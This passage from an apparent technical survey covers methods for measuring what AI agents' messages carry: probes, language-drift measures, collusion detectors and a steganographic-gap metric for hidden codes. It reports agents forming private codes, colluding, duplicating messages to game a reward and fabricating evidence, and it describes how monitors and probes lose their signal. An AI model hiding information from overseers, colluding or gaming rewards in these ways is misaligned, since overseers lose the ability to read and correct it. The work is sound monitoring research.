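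A receiver might also know the fact before the message arrives. *Emergent Language as an Approach to Conscious AI* (2026) proposes a test for this in which each agent sees its own private state only at the first step. A probe should then find the other agent's state in the receiver's memory only after messages have arrived.

### Information that a limited reader can use

"Not found" always means not found by a particular kind of probe. Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, turned this into a definition. Let $\mathcal V$ be a class of readers, such as all linear probes. Each reader $f$ gives probabilities for the room $R$, either with the message $M$ or without it. The remaining uncertainty is the average surprise of the best reader in the class:

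$$H_{\mathcal V}(R\mid M)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[m](r)\right],\qquad H_{\mathcal V}(R)=\inf_{f\in\mathcal V}\mathbb E\left[-\log_2 f[\varnothing](r)\right]$$

Usable information, or V-information, is the reduction that the message brings:

$$I_{\mathcal V}(M\to R)=H_{\mathcal V}(R)-H_{\mathcal V}(R\mid M)$$

If the class contains every possible reader, this quantity equals ordinary mutual information. For a smaller class, it is at most the mutual information, provided the class includes a reader that predicts the correct base rates.

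The average surprise is the log loss that most classifiers already minimise, so a probe's gain in log loss on held-out messages estimates how much information probes of its class can use. Without a message, the loss for the four rooms is 2 bits. A linear probe trained on the messages of the 85% scout should reach a loss of about 0.85 bits, a gain of 1.15 bits. A badly trained probe gives a lower estimate. For example, a probe that names the right room 85% of the time but is always 99% confident has a loss of about 1.25 bits and a gain of only 0.75 bits, and its accuracy alone would not reveal the problem.

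Xu and colleagues proved that for a suitably limited class of probes, the estimation error typically shrinks in proportion to one over the square root of the number of examples. This requires far fewer examples than guarantees about mutual information, which need exponentially many, but the estimate applies only to the chosen class.

Encryption can make the usable information in a message much smaller than the mutual information. Suppose the scout adds random characters to its report, encrypts the result with a public key, and sends it to a worker that holds the private key. Each encrypted message decrypts to exactly one report, so a perfect scout's messages carry the full 2 bits of mutual information. For any probe that can't break the encryption, the usable information is essentially zero. Without the random characters, there would be only four encrypted messages, and a probe could memorise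 which room each one stood for.

When the worker decrypts the message, usable information rises from almost 0 to 2 bits. Computation can never raise mutual information in this way, and Xu and colleagues regard this difference as an advantage of their definition. The difference also explains how a probe can fail on a message but succeed on the state of the receiver that has just read it.

A simple probe can miss the information in a code even if the code isn't secret. Suppose there are two rooms and the scout sends two symbols, which match for north and differ for south. Neither symbol alone gives any information about the room. A linear probe on the two symbols recovers 0 bits, while a small neural network recovers 1.

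The same approach can score a single message by comparing the probability that a probe assigns to the true room with and without the message. As *Mecha-nudges for Machines* (2026) notes, this score can be negative, which means the reader would have done better to ignore the message. Sorting messages by score is a quick way to find the ones that have started to mislead. A later section covers the steganographic gap, which compares the information usable by the receiver with the information usable by an outside reader.

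### Has the probe learned the task by itself?

Larger probes extract more information, but they are also more open to the main objection to probing, which is that a probe may compute the answer itself. Suppose the scout sees a map and the target is always in the room farthest from the door. The scout's hidden state may contain the whole map, and a strong probe could learn to work out the farthest room even if the scout never did. The probe's success would then be weak evidence that the scout had worked out the target's location.

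Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, proposed testing the probe on labels that mean nothing. Their real task was to predict each word's part of speech from the hidden states of ELMo, an early language model. For the control task, they gave every word in the vocabulary a random label, which a probe could get right only by memorising it. Selectivity is accuracy on the real task minus accuracy on the control task:

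| Probe | Real labels | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

The large network gained only 0.1 points on the real task but was much better at memorising. The control can also reverse a comparison between layers. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on ELMo's first layer than on its second (97.2% against 96.6%), but more selective on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Two checkpoints could differ in the same way, so a probe's accuracy might rise during training only because the hidden states had become easier to memorise from.

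The control should preserve any shortcut the probe could use. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) shuffles the real labels among hidden states at the same position in the text, which preserves anything a probe could infer from position alone. For agents, the equivalent is to shuffle the room labels among messages from the same turn and task type.

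Two papers criticize selectivity. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that accuracy on random labels fell substantially when the probed model had random weights, so that accuracy depends on the hidden states as well as on the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that the control task gives each word one fixed label, whereas in real language a word like "love" can be a noun or a verb.

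Another reply is to measure how hard it is for a probe to learn a fact from the messages. Description-length probing does this by counting the bits needed to transmit all the labels to someone who already has the messages. The online version sends the labels in blocks. Each label in the first block takes $\log_2 K$ bits, where $K$ is the number of possible labels. A probe then trains on the blocks sent so far and predicts the labels in the next block, so each later label takes $-\log_2 p$ bits, where $p$ is the probability the probe assigned to that label. The labels for a fact that the probe learns from few examples have a short description.

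*Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) applied this to the part-of-speech task. On ELMo's lowest layer, a neural probe was more accurate on random labels (96.3%) than on real ones (93.7%), but the random labels took 302 kilobits to transmit, compared with 173 for the real ones.

A growing description length could reveal that agents' messages have become a complicated code, even when the fully trained probe remains accurate. Description length would not reveal a simple relabelling, such as using "east" to mean north, because a probe that starts with no knowledge of English needs no more examples to learn that "east" means north than to learn that "north" does.

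### Does the model use what the probe finds?

Even a selective probe shows only that a fact is present. Lowe and colleagues' small agents ignored messages from which a probe could predict the other player's move. Language models can also fail to use information that a probe can find. In *Decodable In-Context State and Model Output Across Training*, Ravulapalli and Chadha (2026) gave models a list of six names with a task for each, followed by distracting text, then asked for one of the tasks. In one version, a probe on the final checkpoint of Pythia-1.4B found the right task in 95.3% of the trials that the model got wrong, compared with 16.7% expected from random guessing.

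Testing whether a model uses a fact requires an intervention. *Amnesic Probing* (2020) removes from the hidden state whatever a linear probe can use to predict the fact, then checks whether the model's behaviour changes. If the worker still goes to the right room after researchers remove the room from its state, it didn't depend on that linear trace, though it may have used another trace. *Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) showed that the original removal method also makes random changes to other content, and that two newer methods are more precise.

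Ravulapalli and Chadha instead pushed the hidden state towards the answer their probe had found. At a late checkpoint, this corrected 66.8% of the model's failures, compared with 7.7% for an equally large push in a wrong direction. The push can therefore change the answer, but the unmodified model may reach its answers in another way.

### Frozen and retrained probes

In a long run, the model keeps changing after the probe has been trained. Researchers can freeze a probe from an early checkpoint and apply it to all later ones, or retrain it at every checkpoint, but either method can give misleading results.

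A frozen probe can fail even when the hidden states still contain the information it was trained to detect. Dingeto (2026), in *Train the Model, Not the Reader*, found that probes on small language models fell to near chance within 1,500 further training steps. A fixed linear transformation with an offset, fitted without labels on hidden states from before and after that training, restored the old probes' performance in all nine cases, which shows that the facts were still there.

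The effect is common in larger models too. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) tested frozen probes for properties such as harmful requests and private data on models with 2 and 7 billion parameters, measuring AUC, the chance that a probe scores a random positive case above a random negative one. After light fine-tuning, 43% to 54% of probes lost at least 0.05 AUC, but in a sample of 42 cases, retraining the probe recovered a median of 98% of the loss.

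A retrained probe has the opposite weakness. It gets labelled examples at every checkpoint, so it can learn a new code along with the receiver. An outside reader has no such labels. The table shows how accurately each probe would predict the room from the messages of the 85% scout, if the frozen probe had trained on plain English:

| What the scout does now | Frozen probe | Retrained probe |
|---|---|---|
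| Names the room in English | 85% | 85% |
| Always says "north" | 25% | 25% |
| Shifts every name one room clockwise | 5% | 85% |
| Names the room in French | About 25% | 85% |

Running both probes is therefore worthwhile. If both scores fall, either the content is gone or this class of probe can no longer recover it. If only the frozen probe's score falls, the content is present in a new form. That form may be harmless, as the French scout shows, but someone still has to check whether an outside reader can follow it.

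The gap between frozen and retrained probes does not exactly measure how much of a frozen probe's decline comes from changed representation, however. When Ravulapalli and Chadha followed one model through reinforcement learning on coding tasks, a frozen probe's accuracy fell from 86.4% to 71.4%, while the accuracy of retrained probes fell to 79.2%. They warn against attributing the 7.8-point difference to changed representation and the rest of the drop to lost information. The retrained probes may also have done worse because the same facts had become harder for a linear probe to extract.

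A gap between probes on hidden states is weak evidence of encoding, because hidden states can change their internal coordinates without any change in the messages. For message text, researchers can avoid this problem by using the same unchanged model to convert every checkpoint's messages to numbers, so that any gap comes from the messages themselves. Dingeto's label-free realignment suits hidden states but would be risky for messages, because a transformation fitted between old and new messages for the same tasks could learn the code and hide it.

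The same paper describes how such a code can arise. Dingeto trained one network to describe hidden states in words and another to reconstruct the states from the description, with no reward for true descriptions. In all five standard runs in a synthetic setting, the pair developed false wording that the reconstruction depended on. Between 53% and 89% of the affected claims mattered to the partner network, but only 8% to 23% mattered to a network trained separately. A probe retrained with labels could probably learn these conventions, but its results would not show that they were private.

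Neither kind of probe remains an independent check if it becomes part of the training objective. In *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026), a frozen probe used in fine-tuning stopped flagging harmful text, although a new probe could still have separated harmful from harmless. Dingeto instead trained models with built-in predictors meant to keep chosen facts readable. With 512 rare target words, one version of the predictors minimised its loss by always answering "absent", and tests with a new probe showed that nothing had become readable.

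### Probes on teams of language models

Probes of language-model teams have mostly been used to detect secret collusion, which is a different target from message content but raises similar problems. In *Detecting Multi-Agent Collusion Through Multi-Agent Interpretability* (2026), Rose, Cullen and colleagues probed every agent in a team and combined the scores. Probes trained on committee discussions transferred to a blackjack task, where the best method for each of four models reached an AUC of 0.99 to 1.00. Claude Sonnet, reading only the transcripts, caught 11 of 20 colluding runs even when given examples from the committee task. The probes transferred only partially to settings where nobody had told the agents to collude.

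These probes may have detected the instruction to collude rather than collusion itself. Mohsin and Rahman (2026), in *What Do Collusion Probes Read?*, added agents that received the same secret instruction and refused it. The published method couldn't separate them from colluders, with an AUC of 0.46. A probe trained with refusers as counterexamples scored 1.00, but only 0.61 once the researchers removed the instruction and private messages from the model's context. A probe trained on agents that had the same prompt and chose freely whether to join scored 0.73 with the same text removed.

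Probing the scout raises the same problem. Its prompt contains the target's room, so a probe on its hidden state while it writes may find the room even if the message omits it. To measure the message, researchers can feed the text to a model that hasn't seen the scout's prompt and probe that model. Timing also matters. A rule that only checked the committees' votes detected successful collusion with an AUC of 0.990 after the vote and detected nothing before it. Researchers should likewise probe the worker before it enters a room, because afterward the probe may detect the action instead of the message.

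### A Diplomacy run read by another model

All these probes need someone to choose in advance which fact to look for. In *Data-Centric Interpretability for LLM-based Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning*, Yan, Yu and colleagues (2026) searched for changes nobody had specified. They trained Qwen3-235B to play Diplomacy, a seven-player strategy game in which players negotiate in ordinary language. They collected 6,400 rollouts from two runs of 25 steps, but most of the analysis used 900 rollouts from the run that improved.

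One method used a sparse autoencoder, a network that represents hidden states as a large set of features, only a few of which are active at a time. Many features correspond to a recognisable concept. The hidden states came from a separate Gemma model that read the transcripts. Its weights never changed, so trends in the features reflected changes in the text. Yan and colleagues looked for features that rose or fell over training and used a language model to group similar ones. In the other method, language models summarised the rollouts and each batch, then proposed hypotheses about what had changed.

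The features showed that the agent increasingly adopted a Napoleonic persona and proposed dividing the map into spheres of influence. It also sent duplicate messages. The agent received 0.02 points per message during movement phases, so 50 duplicates earned as much as the direct reward for capturing a supply centre, even though they added no information. It began to duplicate its diary entries too, which earned no reward. The summaries showed broader changes, such as growing hostility towards Germany.

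Yan and colleagues tested the hypotheses in three ways. Three experts rated whether each one seemed helpful. Then language-model judges classified text as early or late, with and without the hypothesis. Finally, 32 volunteers did the same task for 18 of the hypotheses.

| Source of hypotheses | Experts' helpfulness rating | Significantly helped model judges |
|---|---|---|
| Grouped features | 0.85 | 26 of 29 |
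| Single features | 0.63 | 9 of 20 |
| Model-written summaries | 0.90 | 3 of 14 |

The experts gave their highest rating to the summaries, which helped the judges least. The hypothesis about spheres of influence raised the volunteers' accuracy by 52 percentage points, and the one about imperial role-play raised it by 35. The only hypothesis from the summaries that helped was the one about Germany. A hypothesis about switching to foreign languages raised the model judges' accuracy by 34 points but lowered the volunteers' by 28, partly because several of the text samples contained no foreign language. Each hypothesis received only about 15 responses, so the individual figures are rough. The short samples also put the summaries at a disadvantage, because the summaries describe strategies that unfold over a whole game.

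The features covered the agent's private reasoning and tool calls as well as its messages, and the study did not test what other players learned from the messages. A classifier using 20 features could distinguish the two runs from step 6, while their rewards diverged only at step 9. The signal came mainly from one feature, which tracked whether the agent correctly used the tool that ends a phase of the game.

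## Has the language of the messages drifted from ordinary language?

Language drift occurs when agents' language moves away from ordinary human usage during training. The Diplomacy agent picked up odd habits, but people could still read its messages. Other agents have ended up writing messages that only a trained partner could use, or ordinary sentences whose words had changed meaning. Measuring drift requires a standard that training doesn't change, such as a frozen language model or a person.

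### Fluency, meaning and interpretation

Lazaridou, Potapenko and Tieleman (2020), in *Multi-agent Communication meets Natural Language*, distinguished three kinds of drift and proposed a measure for each:

- **Structural drift** is a loss of fluency or grammar. Its measure is $\log p(m)$, the log-probability of the message under a fixed language model.
- **Semantic drift** means that the words no longer fit what they are supposed to describe. Its measure is $\log p(m\mid i)$, the log-probability under a fixed model that also sees the true referent $i$.
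- **Pragmatic drift** means that the trained listener takes a message to mean something a person would not. Its measure is the listener's success rate minus a person's.

In the four-room task, suppose the fixed models assign equal probability to each word overall, and 85% probability to the scout sending the correct word when the room is given. The worker has adapted to whatever the scout does.

| What the scout does | Structural | Semantic | Pragmatic |
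|---|---|---|---|
| Names the room truthfully | −2 bits | −0.85 bits | 0 points |
| Shifts every name one room clockwise | −2 bits | −4.12 bits | 80 points |
| Always says "north" | −2 bits | −3.30 bits | 0 points |

The structural measure is the same in every row because every message is a normal English word. The semantic measure falls under both encoding and suppression, and only the pragmatic gap distinguishes them. Subtracting the structural column from the semantic column gives the outside model's scores that were compared earlier with the sender's own probabilities.

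Lazaridou and colleagues tried the measures on networks that are tiny by current standards. A speaker saw two cartoon scenes and described one of them, and a listener had to pick it out, so a blind guess would be right half the time. Most speakers started as captioning models trained on human descriptions. One listener learned along with the speaker, while a second had learned from human captions beforehand and never changed. People also played the game, with about 400 trials per speaker. The table gives results for pairs of similar pictures.

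| Speaker | Trained partner | Fixed listener | People | $\log p(m)$ | $\log p(m\mid i)$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Code invented from scratch | 0.98 | – | 0.50 | – | – |
| Captioning model, no reward training | 0.77 | 0.73 | 0.78 | −8.6 | −7.7 |
| Reward training, no penalty | 0.82 | 0.63 | 0.62 | −442.0 | −279.6 |
| Reward training with a penalty for leaving the original model | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.69 | −11.8 | −10.8 |
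| Reranker, choosing on reward alone | 0.92 | 0.81 | 0.81 | −10.2 | −8.8 |
| Reranker with its own model of the listener | 0.83 | 0.84 | 0.86 | −10.0 | −8.6 |

The invented code worked almost perfectly between partners but was useless to people. After reward training without a penalty, a captioning model wrote "it is camping camping" and kept repeating the last word. Part of the fall in log-probability to −442 may come from length, because a message's log-probability is a sum over its words. But even spread over 25 words, the length of the longest caption, it comes to about −18 per word, well below the −7.9 that a model would score by giving all 2,685 words in the vocabulary the same probability.

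### Fluent sentences that mean something else

The rerankers can't lose their grammar in this way, because a frozen captioning model writes 20 candidate sentences and reward training affects only the choice among them. Yet the reranker that chose on reward alone sometimes used "tree" for "ground", as in "the tent is in the tree". Its average scores barely reveal this, since they are within 0.2 of those of the other reranker, with which people did better. Monitoring only averages could therefore miss a change in a few words, and checking only fluency would give no reason to flag "tree".

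*Countering Language Drift via Visual Grounding* (Lee, Cho and Kiela, 2019) had already shown that fluency and meaning can change in opposite directions. One agent translated French into English, a second translated that English into German, and the first earned reward when the second assigned a high probability to the correct German. Each sentence came with a human English translation, so the researchers could score the English messages with BLEU, which counts word sequences shared with a reference on a scale from 0 to 100. Training raised the BLEU score for German from 16.3 to 24.5 and lowered the score for English from 27.2 to 12.4. One trained pair used "punk" for "child" in 15 of 35 cases, although nothing in the training data linked the two words.

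Adding a reward for fluent English brought the English score back to 21.6, and a further reward for matching a picture of the scene raised it to 23.7. The messages trained for fluency alone were slightly more fluent than those trained with pictures, so a fluency check would have ranked them higher despite their lower English score. Messages trained for fluency alone could also lose content. In one example, the message mentioned an old man's jacket but not that it was black, and the German translation omitted the color too.

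Simple word counts showed some signs of drift in this experiment. On one test set, reward training increased the number of different tokens the agent used from 4,657 to 4,933 but reduced the number per sentence from 17.9 to 13.6. The agent was using more of the vocabulary overall but repeating itself within each message.

Even true, fluent sentences can have a private meaning. In another test, Lazaridou and colleagues let the speaker choose only among captions that people had written for the target picture. When training updated only the component that chose the caption, people scored slightly higher than the trained partner (0.92 against 0.88). When it also updated both agents' vision networks, the partner's score rose to 0.96 and people's fell to 0.88. In one round the speaker said "Mike has a hat", which was true of both pictures, yet the partner picked the right one. The pair had presumably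 attached some extra meaning to the sentence, perhaps the colour of the hat. Neither $\log p(m)$ nor $\log p(m\mid i)$ can detect this, because the sentence is good English and describes the target correctly.

Human trials at every checkpoint would be slow, but the fixed listener was a useful substitute. Its scores significantly predicted human success and, for the speakers in the table, were always within 0.08 of the human scores. It became less accurate when it supplied the speakers' reward. One speaker, which learned captioning and the game together, scored 0.71 with both the fixed listener and people. After the researchers retrained that speaker using the fixed listener as the source of reward, it scored 0.80 with the listener and 0.68 with people. A fixed reader used to measure drift should therefore not also be used to compute the reward.

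### Comparing the words with the actions

A message-to-action table, such as the one used earlier to compute CIC, records what the receiver does after each kind of message. Drift can be measured by adding up the probabilities off the diagonal, where the action differs from the ordinary meaning of the word. Unlike CIC, this sum depends on the order of the rows. For the worker that follows the word 70% of the time, the sum is $4\times 0.3=1.2$. If the worker learns the shifted code, CIC stays at 0.64 bits and the sum rises to 3.6. A worker that ignores the message and picks a room at random has a sum of 3, so both measures are necessary to distinguish a new code from inattention.

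Jacob, Lewis and Andreas (2021), in *Multitasking Inhibits Semantic Drift*, made such a table for a real-time strategy game. An instructor network chose one of 500 commands written by people, such as "attack with dragon", and an executor network controlled the units. Since the list of commands was fixed, the messages could not become ungrammatical, and any drift had to be in how the executor responded to them. The researchers took the commands that named a unit to build and counted how often the executor built each type of unit.

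The off-diagonal sum was 2.98 after joint training on one version of the game, and 1.98 when one executor served three instructors, each playing under different rules about which units beat which. "Swordman" shifted further than other words. Spearmen were slightly stronger than swordsmen overall, so an executor that built spearmen when told to build swordsmen tended to win more.

The researchers also paired the executor with an instructor that had only imitated people. In the single-version case, this lowered the win rate from 65.7% to 48.4%. With three times as much training, the drop was larger, from 86.9% to 59.2%. Some of the drop must come from the imitating instructor's poorer strategy, but its growth with more training is consistent with continued drift.

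Jacob and colleagues also analysed a game with two situations, two words and two actions. Let $\theta_I$ be the probability that the instructor uses the ordinary word and $\theta_E$ the probability that the executor takes it in its ordinary sense. The reward pushes each agent towards whichever convention the other follows more than half the time. They proved that the pair ends up with the words reversed whenever

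$$\theta_I+\theta_E<1$$

An executor at 0.6 will therefore abandon the ordinary meaning if its instructor starts at 0.3. A second instructor, whose game pairs situations and actions the other way round, cancels the initial push on the executor, which then keeps any ordinary meaning it started with. Agents built on current language models would start with both values near 1, and agents that start there do not drift in this simple game. But the game has no penalty on length and no randomness in training, and either could make a real team's language drift.

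Researchers can also test words directly. In *Verifiable Semantics for Agent-to-Agent Communication*, two agents judge whether a term applies to each of several events, and the term passes if an upper confidence bound on their contradiction rate is low enough. If that bound must be below 5% at 95% confidence, a term needs at least 52 comparisons to pass, even if the agents never contradict each other. In a simulation with six colour words, the researchers changed how one agent used a word partway through. Disagreement on approved terms rose from 2.2% to 4.6%, and repeating the test removed the altered term and brought disagreement back to about 2%. But two agents that drift together still agree, so "east" would pass if a scout and worker both used it for north. To detect this kind of drift, one of the two agents must be a frozen early checkpoint.

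### Penalties that hold language near the original model

Developers can also build a standard into training. The usual method subtracts a penalty for moving away from a reference model $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, often the model from which reinforcement learning started. As *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) sets out, training then maximises

$$\mathbb E\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,\mathbb E_x\left[D\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

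where $r$ is the reward and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. In practice, each token $y_t$ contributes about $\beta$ times the difference between its log-probabilities under the two models.

The reference model sees the same prompt as the sender, so this penalty covers some changes of meaning as well as fluency. If the reference is the truthful 85% scout, shifting every name one room clockwise incurs a penalty of 3.27 bits per message, and always saying "north" incurs 3.30. All 24 pairings of words and rooms earn the same task reward, so in principle even a small penalty makes the English pairing score highest. A large enough gain from another source, such as shorter messages, could still outweigh the penalty.

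*Training Language Models for Social Deduction with Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Sarkar, Liu and Xia, 2025) provides direct evidence from language models trained as a team. Its 1.5-billion-parameter agents played a version of Among Us in which four crewmates try to identify one impostor through discussion and then vote. When the penalty was too weak, every model trained by reinforcement learning stopped using English within a few iterations. The models produced random tokens in discussions, and their performance stopped improving. Communication had therefore broken down, and there was no sign of an efficient private code.

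Another failure in the same project looks more like suppression. When all the crewmates learned at once, they sometimes sent only blank lines. The impostor was then the only one to speak, and the crewmates voted out whoever spoke. They won nearly every game against impostors that hadn't yet adapted. The blank messages contained no detail about what the crewmates had seen and left little for a measure of fluency to assess. Freezing one crewmate, so that it could not learn the new convention, solved the problem. The final teams spoke English, but Sarkar and colleagues report that crewmates often made up evidence against the right suspect. Those messages would have passed a semantic check that covered only the name of the accused.

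### What the divergence theorems cover

The three measures of 2020 each look at one aspect of a message. Sullivan and Koller define drift more broadly, as the distance of a model $\pi$ from a human distribution $P^{HL}$ over reasoning texts and answers together:

$$LD(\pi)=\mathbb E_x\left[D\big(P^{HL}(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot\mid x)\big)\right]$$

Nobody can compute $LD$, because nobody has $P^{HL}$, but it is useful in proofs. Its direction matters because the training penalty grows when a model writes text that is unlikely under its reference model, whereas $LD$ grows when a model stops writing things that people write. If people sometimes call the north room "north" and sometimes "the top one", a scout that only ever says "north" has infinite drift, although everyone can understand it.

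Their first theorem, on reinforcement learning, uses a constructed example in which a model responds to each question with the text people are least likely to write, followed by the best answer. Increasing the share of this behaviour mixed into the original model never lowers the reward, but drift grows without limit. Actual training runs need not follow this path, and Sullivan and Koller cite evidence that reinforcement learning tends to find solutions close to the starting model. Their second theorem gives a finite limit on drift for supervised training, but that limit may be high, so a particular supervised run can still drift further than a particular reinforcement learning run. This section discusses the third theorem, on the trade-off in limiting drift, after the experiments.

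### Guessing the answer from part of the text

Because the distance can't be measured, Sullivan and Koller tested legibility instead. They trained base models of 1 to 1.5 billion parameters from the Llama, Gemma and Qwen families on school arithmetic. Each model had five runs of reinforcement learning and five of supervised training on worked solutions, 30 runs in all. The researchers cut each reasoning text at ten points, from the start to nine-tenths of the way through. Three small outside models then predicted the trained model's final answer from the cut text, without seeing the question. A prediction counted as correct if it matched the trained model's answer, even when that answer was wrong.

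The last two columns below give the area between the legibility curves for the two training methods. A negative number means text from reinforcement learning was harder to follow.

| Model | Accuracy, reinforcement learning | Accuracy, supervised | Legibility to outside models | Legibility to the other runs of the same kind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama | 23% | 32% | −0.24 | −0.17 |
| Gemma | 12% | 24% | −0.17 | −0.09 |
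| Qwen | 79% | 63% | +0.02 | +0.56 |

Llama and Gemma drifted more under reinforcement learning, and the difference remained when checkpoints of similar accuracy were compared. In one Llama run, for example, the model confused the cost of a dog with the cost of grooming it. Qwen showed almost no difference. Before training, it already gave the right answer in about 61% of cases, compared with 8% for Llama and 3% for Gemma. But it often ran on into new questions, so much of what it had to learn was when to stop. Sullivan and Koller conclude that drift occurs when a model discovers new behaviour on tasks it can't yet do. The results fit that conclusion, but they come from three models and one dataset, and Qwen differs from the other two in more than its starting accuracy.

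The last column suggests that the Llama and Gemma runs drifted in different directions, since their messages were harder for sister runs to follow than messages from supervised training. Some of this gap is expected because the supervised runs all copied the same worked solutions. Even so, a model from a separate run may not share the same language despite similar training, which may make it unreliable as an outside reader.

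The test builds on *Measuring Weak-to-Strong Legibility of Reasoning Models* (Roytburg and Sridhar, 2026), which gave weaker models incomplete reasoning texts and checked whether they could finish the task. Across 84,000 texts from 12 models, those from the highest-performing and the most concise models helped the weaker models least. Concision could explain this without any drift in word meanings, because a text that skips easy steps is hard for a weaker model to continue.

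All of this evidence concerns the reasoning text of single models, where the same model writes and reads the text. In a team, the receiver also has to learn any new usage, which may slow drift between agents with separate weights. The test transfers easily to teams, because researchers can cut a scout's message short and ask an outside model to predict where the worker will go.

### Must a limit on drift limit reward?

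The third theorem of Sullivan and Koller states that for any limit on $LD$, some looser limit allows a higher maximum reward. From this they argue that developers can't keep reasoning readable without giving up performance. The proof assumes that people have some chance, however small, of giving any answer, including wrong ones, and that the highest possible reward requires the model to give the best answer with certainty. The best possible model therefore never gives the wrong answers that people sometimes give, which makes its drift infinite whatever its reasoning looks like, so every finite limit excludes it.

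The theorem doesn't determine how much reward is at stake, but a simple case does. Suppose people get a fraction $h$ of the questions right and the model has to get a fraction $a$ right. The least drift that allows this is

$$h\log_2\frac{h}{a}+(1-h)\log_2\frac{1-h}{1-a}$$

The model reaches this minimum by writing what people write when they get the answer right, only more often. With $h=85\%$:

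| Model's accuracy | Least possible drift |
|---|---|
| 85% | 0 bits |
| 99% | 0.40 bits |
| 99.9% | 0.89 bits |
| 99.99% | 1.38 bits |

Each tenfold cut in errors adds about half a bit for the whole text. A limit of 1 bit would lower accuracy by at most 0.06 percentage points. If people were right only 1% of the time, a model that was right 99% of the time would need 6.5 bits, which is still small for a text of several hundred words.

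Sullivan and Koller reply that on problems at the frontier, human reasoning mostly leads to wrong answers, so either the reasoning or its meaning has to change. But people may easily follow a proof that they would rarely find themselves. $LD$ measures how rare a text is among people, not how legible it is. The theorem also does not apply to the usual training penalty, because that penalty measures divergence in the opposite direction. If the reference model is right 85% of the time, a model that is always right can diverge from it by as little as 0.23 bits. A strong penalty may still lower the reward, but no theorem implies that every finite limit on divergence must do so.

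In published experiments with communicating agents, keeping messages close to ordinary language has reduced task performance only slightly, or even improved it. In *Optima*, Chen, Yuan and colleagues (2024) trained pairs of language-model agents with an extra reward for conversations to which the original model assigned high probability. Removing this reward lowered task scores in all six of their comparisons, by 0.1 to 7.5 points, apparently because messages became too terse and left out information. The table compares their best-performing method with the earlier picture and translation games.

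| Task | Constraint on language | Score without it | Score with it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Picking the right picture | Penalty for leaving the original model | 0.82 | 0.79 |
| Translation through English, BLEU | Reward for fluency | 24.5 | 26.9 |
| Translation through English, BLEU | Rewards for fluency and matching a picture | 24.5 | 27.9 |
| Questions with the evidence split between two agents, F1 | Reward for likelihood under the original model | 66.7 | 74.2 |
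| Science questions, accuracy | Reward for likelihood under the original model | 76.3 | 77.1 |

Lee and colleagues suggest that the gains arise because the constraints narrow the range of languages that the agents have to search. These results come from small models and short training, with constraints that the researchers had tuned. They show that a well-chosen constraint can do little harm to performance, but not how much harm one would do in a long run on much harder problems.

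The evidence on the other side comes from single models. Sullivan and Koller did not test their third theorem by experiment, but they point to DeepSeek-R1-Zero, which mixed English and Chinese in its reasoning. A penalty for mixing made the text more readable but lowered performance. However, they doubt that mixing languages is drift in their sense, since bilingual people do it too. They also cite Jose (2025), who found that removing the illegible parts of reasoning texts made models considerably less accurate. Those parts evidently helped models that had learned to write that way, but the experiment does not show whether the same models could have learned to do as well in plain English.

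## Does the receiver get more from a message than an outside reader does?

Researchers can test whether a message contains anything an outside reader misses by giving it to both the receiver and an outside reader and comparing how much it helps each of them. Strange wording isn't enough evidence, because it shows only that the text has moved away from ordinary language.

### Why odd wording is a poor clue

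*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes the reasoning text of OpenAI's o3 as a distinct dialect that can be hard to interpret. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos 5 reports that the model's reasoning is somewhat denser and contains more jargon than that of earlier Claude models. These odd words might be a private code or harmless habits left over from training. Text that looks normal can also hide a code, as the scout's shifted room names do.

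Steganography is hiding information in innocent-looking material. Classical detection methods learn the statistics of messages known to be innocent and flag any message that departs from them. Anwar and colleagues point out that this is circular for language models, because collecting innocent samples requires knowing which texts hide something. Samples from another model are a poor substitute, since normal reasoning text varies between models. Even a perfect sample would not expose every code, because some methods of hiding information reproduce the statistics of innocent text exactly. Messages from before team training are an unreliable sample too, because training also changes a team's style for harmless reasons, so later messages would look different even without a code.

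### Subtracting the reader's gain from the receiver's

Hidden content is useful only if it changes what the receiver does. Anwar and colleagues therefore measure how much a message improves the receiver's decisions, and compare this with the improvement for an outside reader of similar ability that doesn't know the code. Let $U(Y\mid X)$ be the best average score a reader can reach on a question $Y$ from the context $X$, and $U(Y\mid X,M)$ the best score once it also has the message $M$. The receiver's gain is

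$$I_{\text{rec}}=U_{\text{rec}}(Y\mid X,M)-U_{\text{rec}}(Y\mid X)$$

and the outside reader's gain, $I_{\text{sen}}$, has the same form. These gains are usable information with a score such as accuracy in place of log loss. The steganographic gap and its normalised form are

$$\Delta=I_{\text{rec}}-I_{\text{sen}},\qquad \tilde\Delta=\frac{\Delta}{I_{\text{rec}}}=1-\frac{I_{\text{sen}}}{I_{\text{rec}}}$$

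The scout identifies the right room 85% of the time but always names the next room clockwise. The worker knows about the shift, so the message raises its success rate from 25% to 85%, a gain of 60 percentage points. An outside reader that took the message literally would drop to 5%, but under the definition every reader may ignore the message, so its best score stays at 25% and its gain is 0. The gap between the two gains is 60 points, and the normalised gap is 1. In practice, researchers apply this rule by using the higher of the reader's scores with and without the message.

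| What the scout does | Worker's gain | Outside reader's gain | Gap | Normalised gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names the room truthfully | 60 points | 60 points | 0 | 0 |
| Swaps only "north" and "east" | 60 points | 20 points | 40 points | 0.67 |
| Shifts every name one room clockwise | 60 points | 0 | 60 points | 1 |
| Always says "north" | 0 | 0 | 0 | Undefined |

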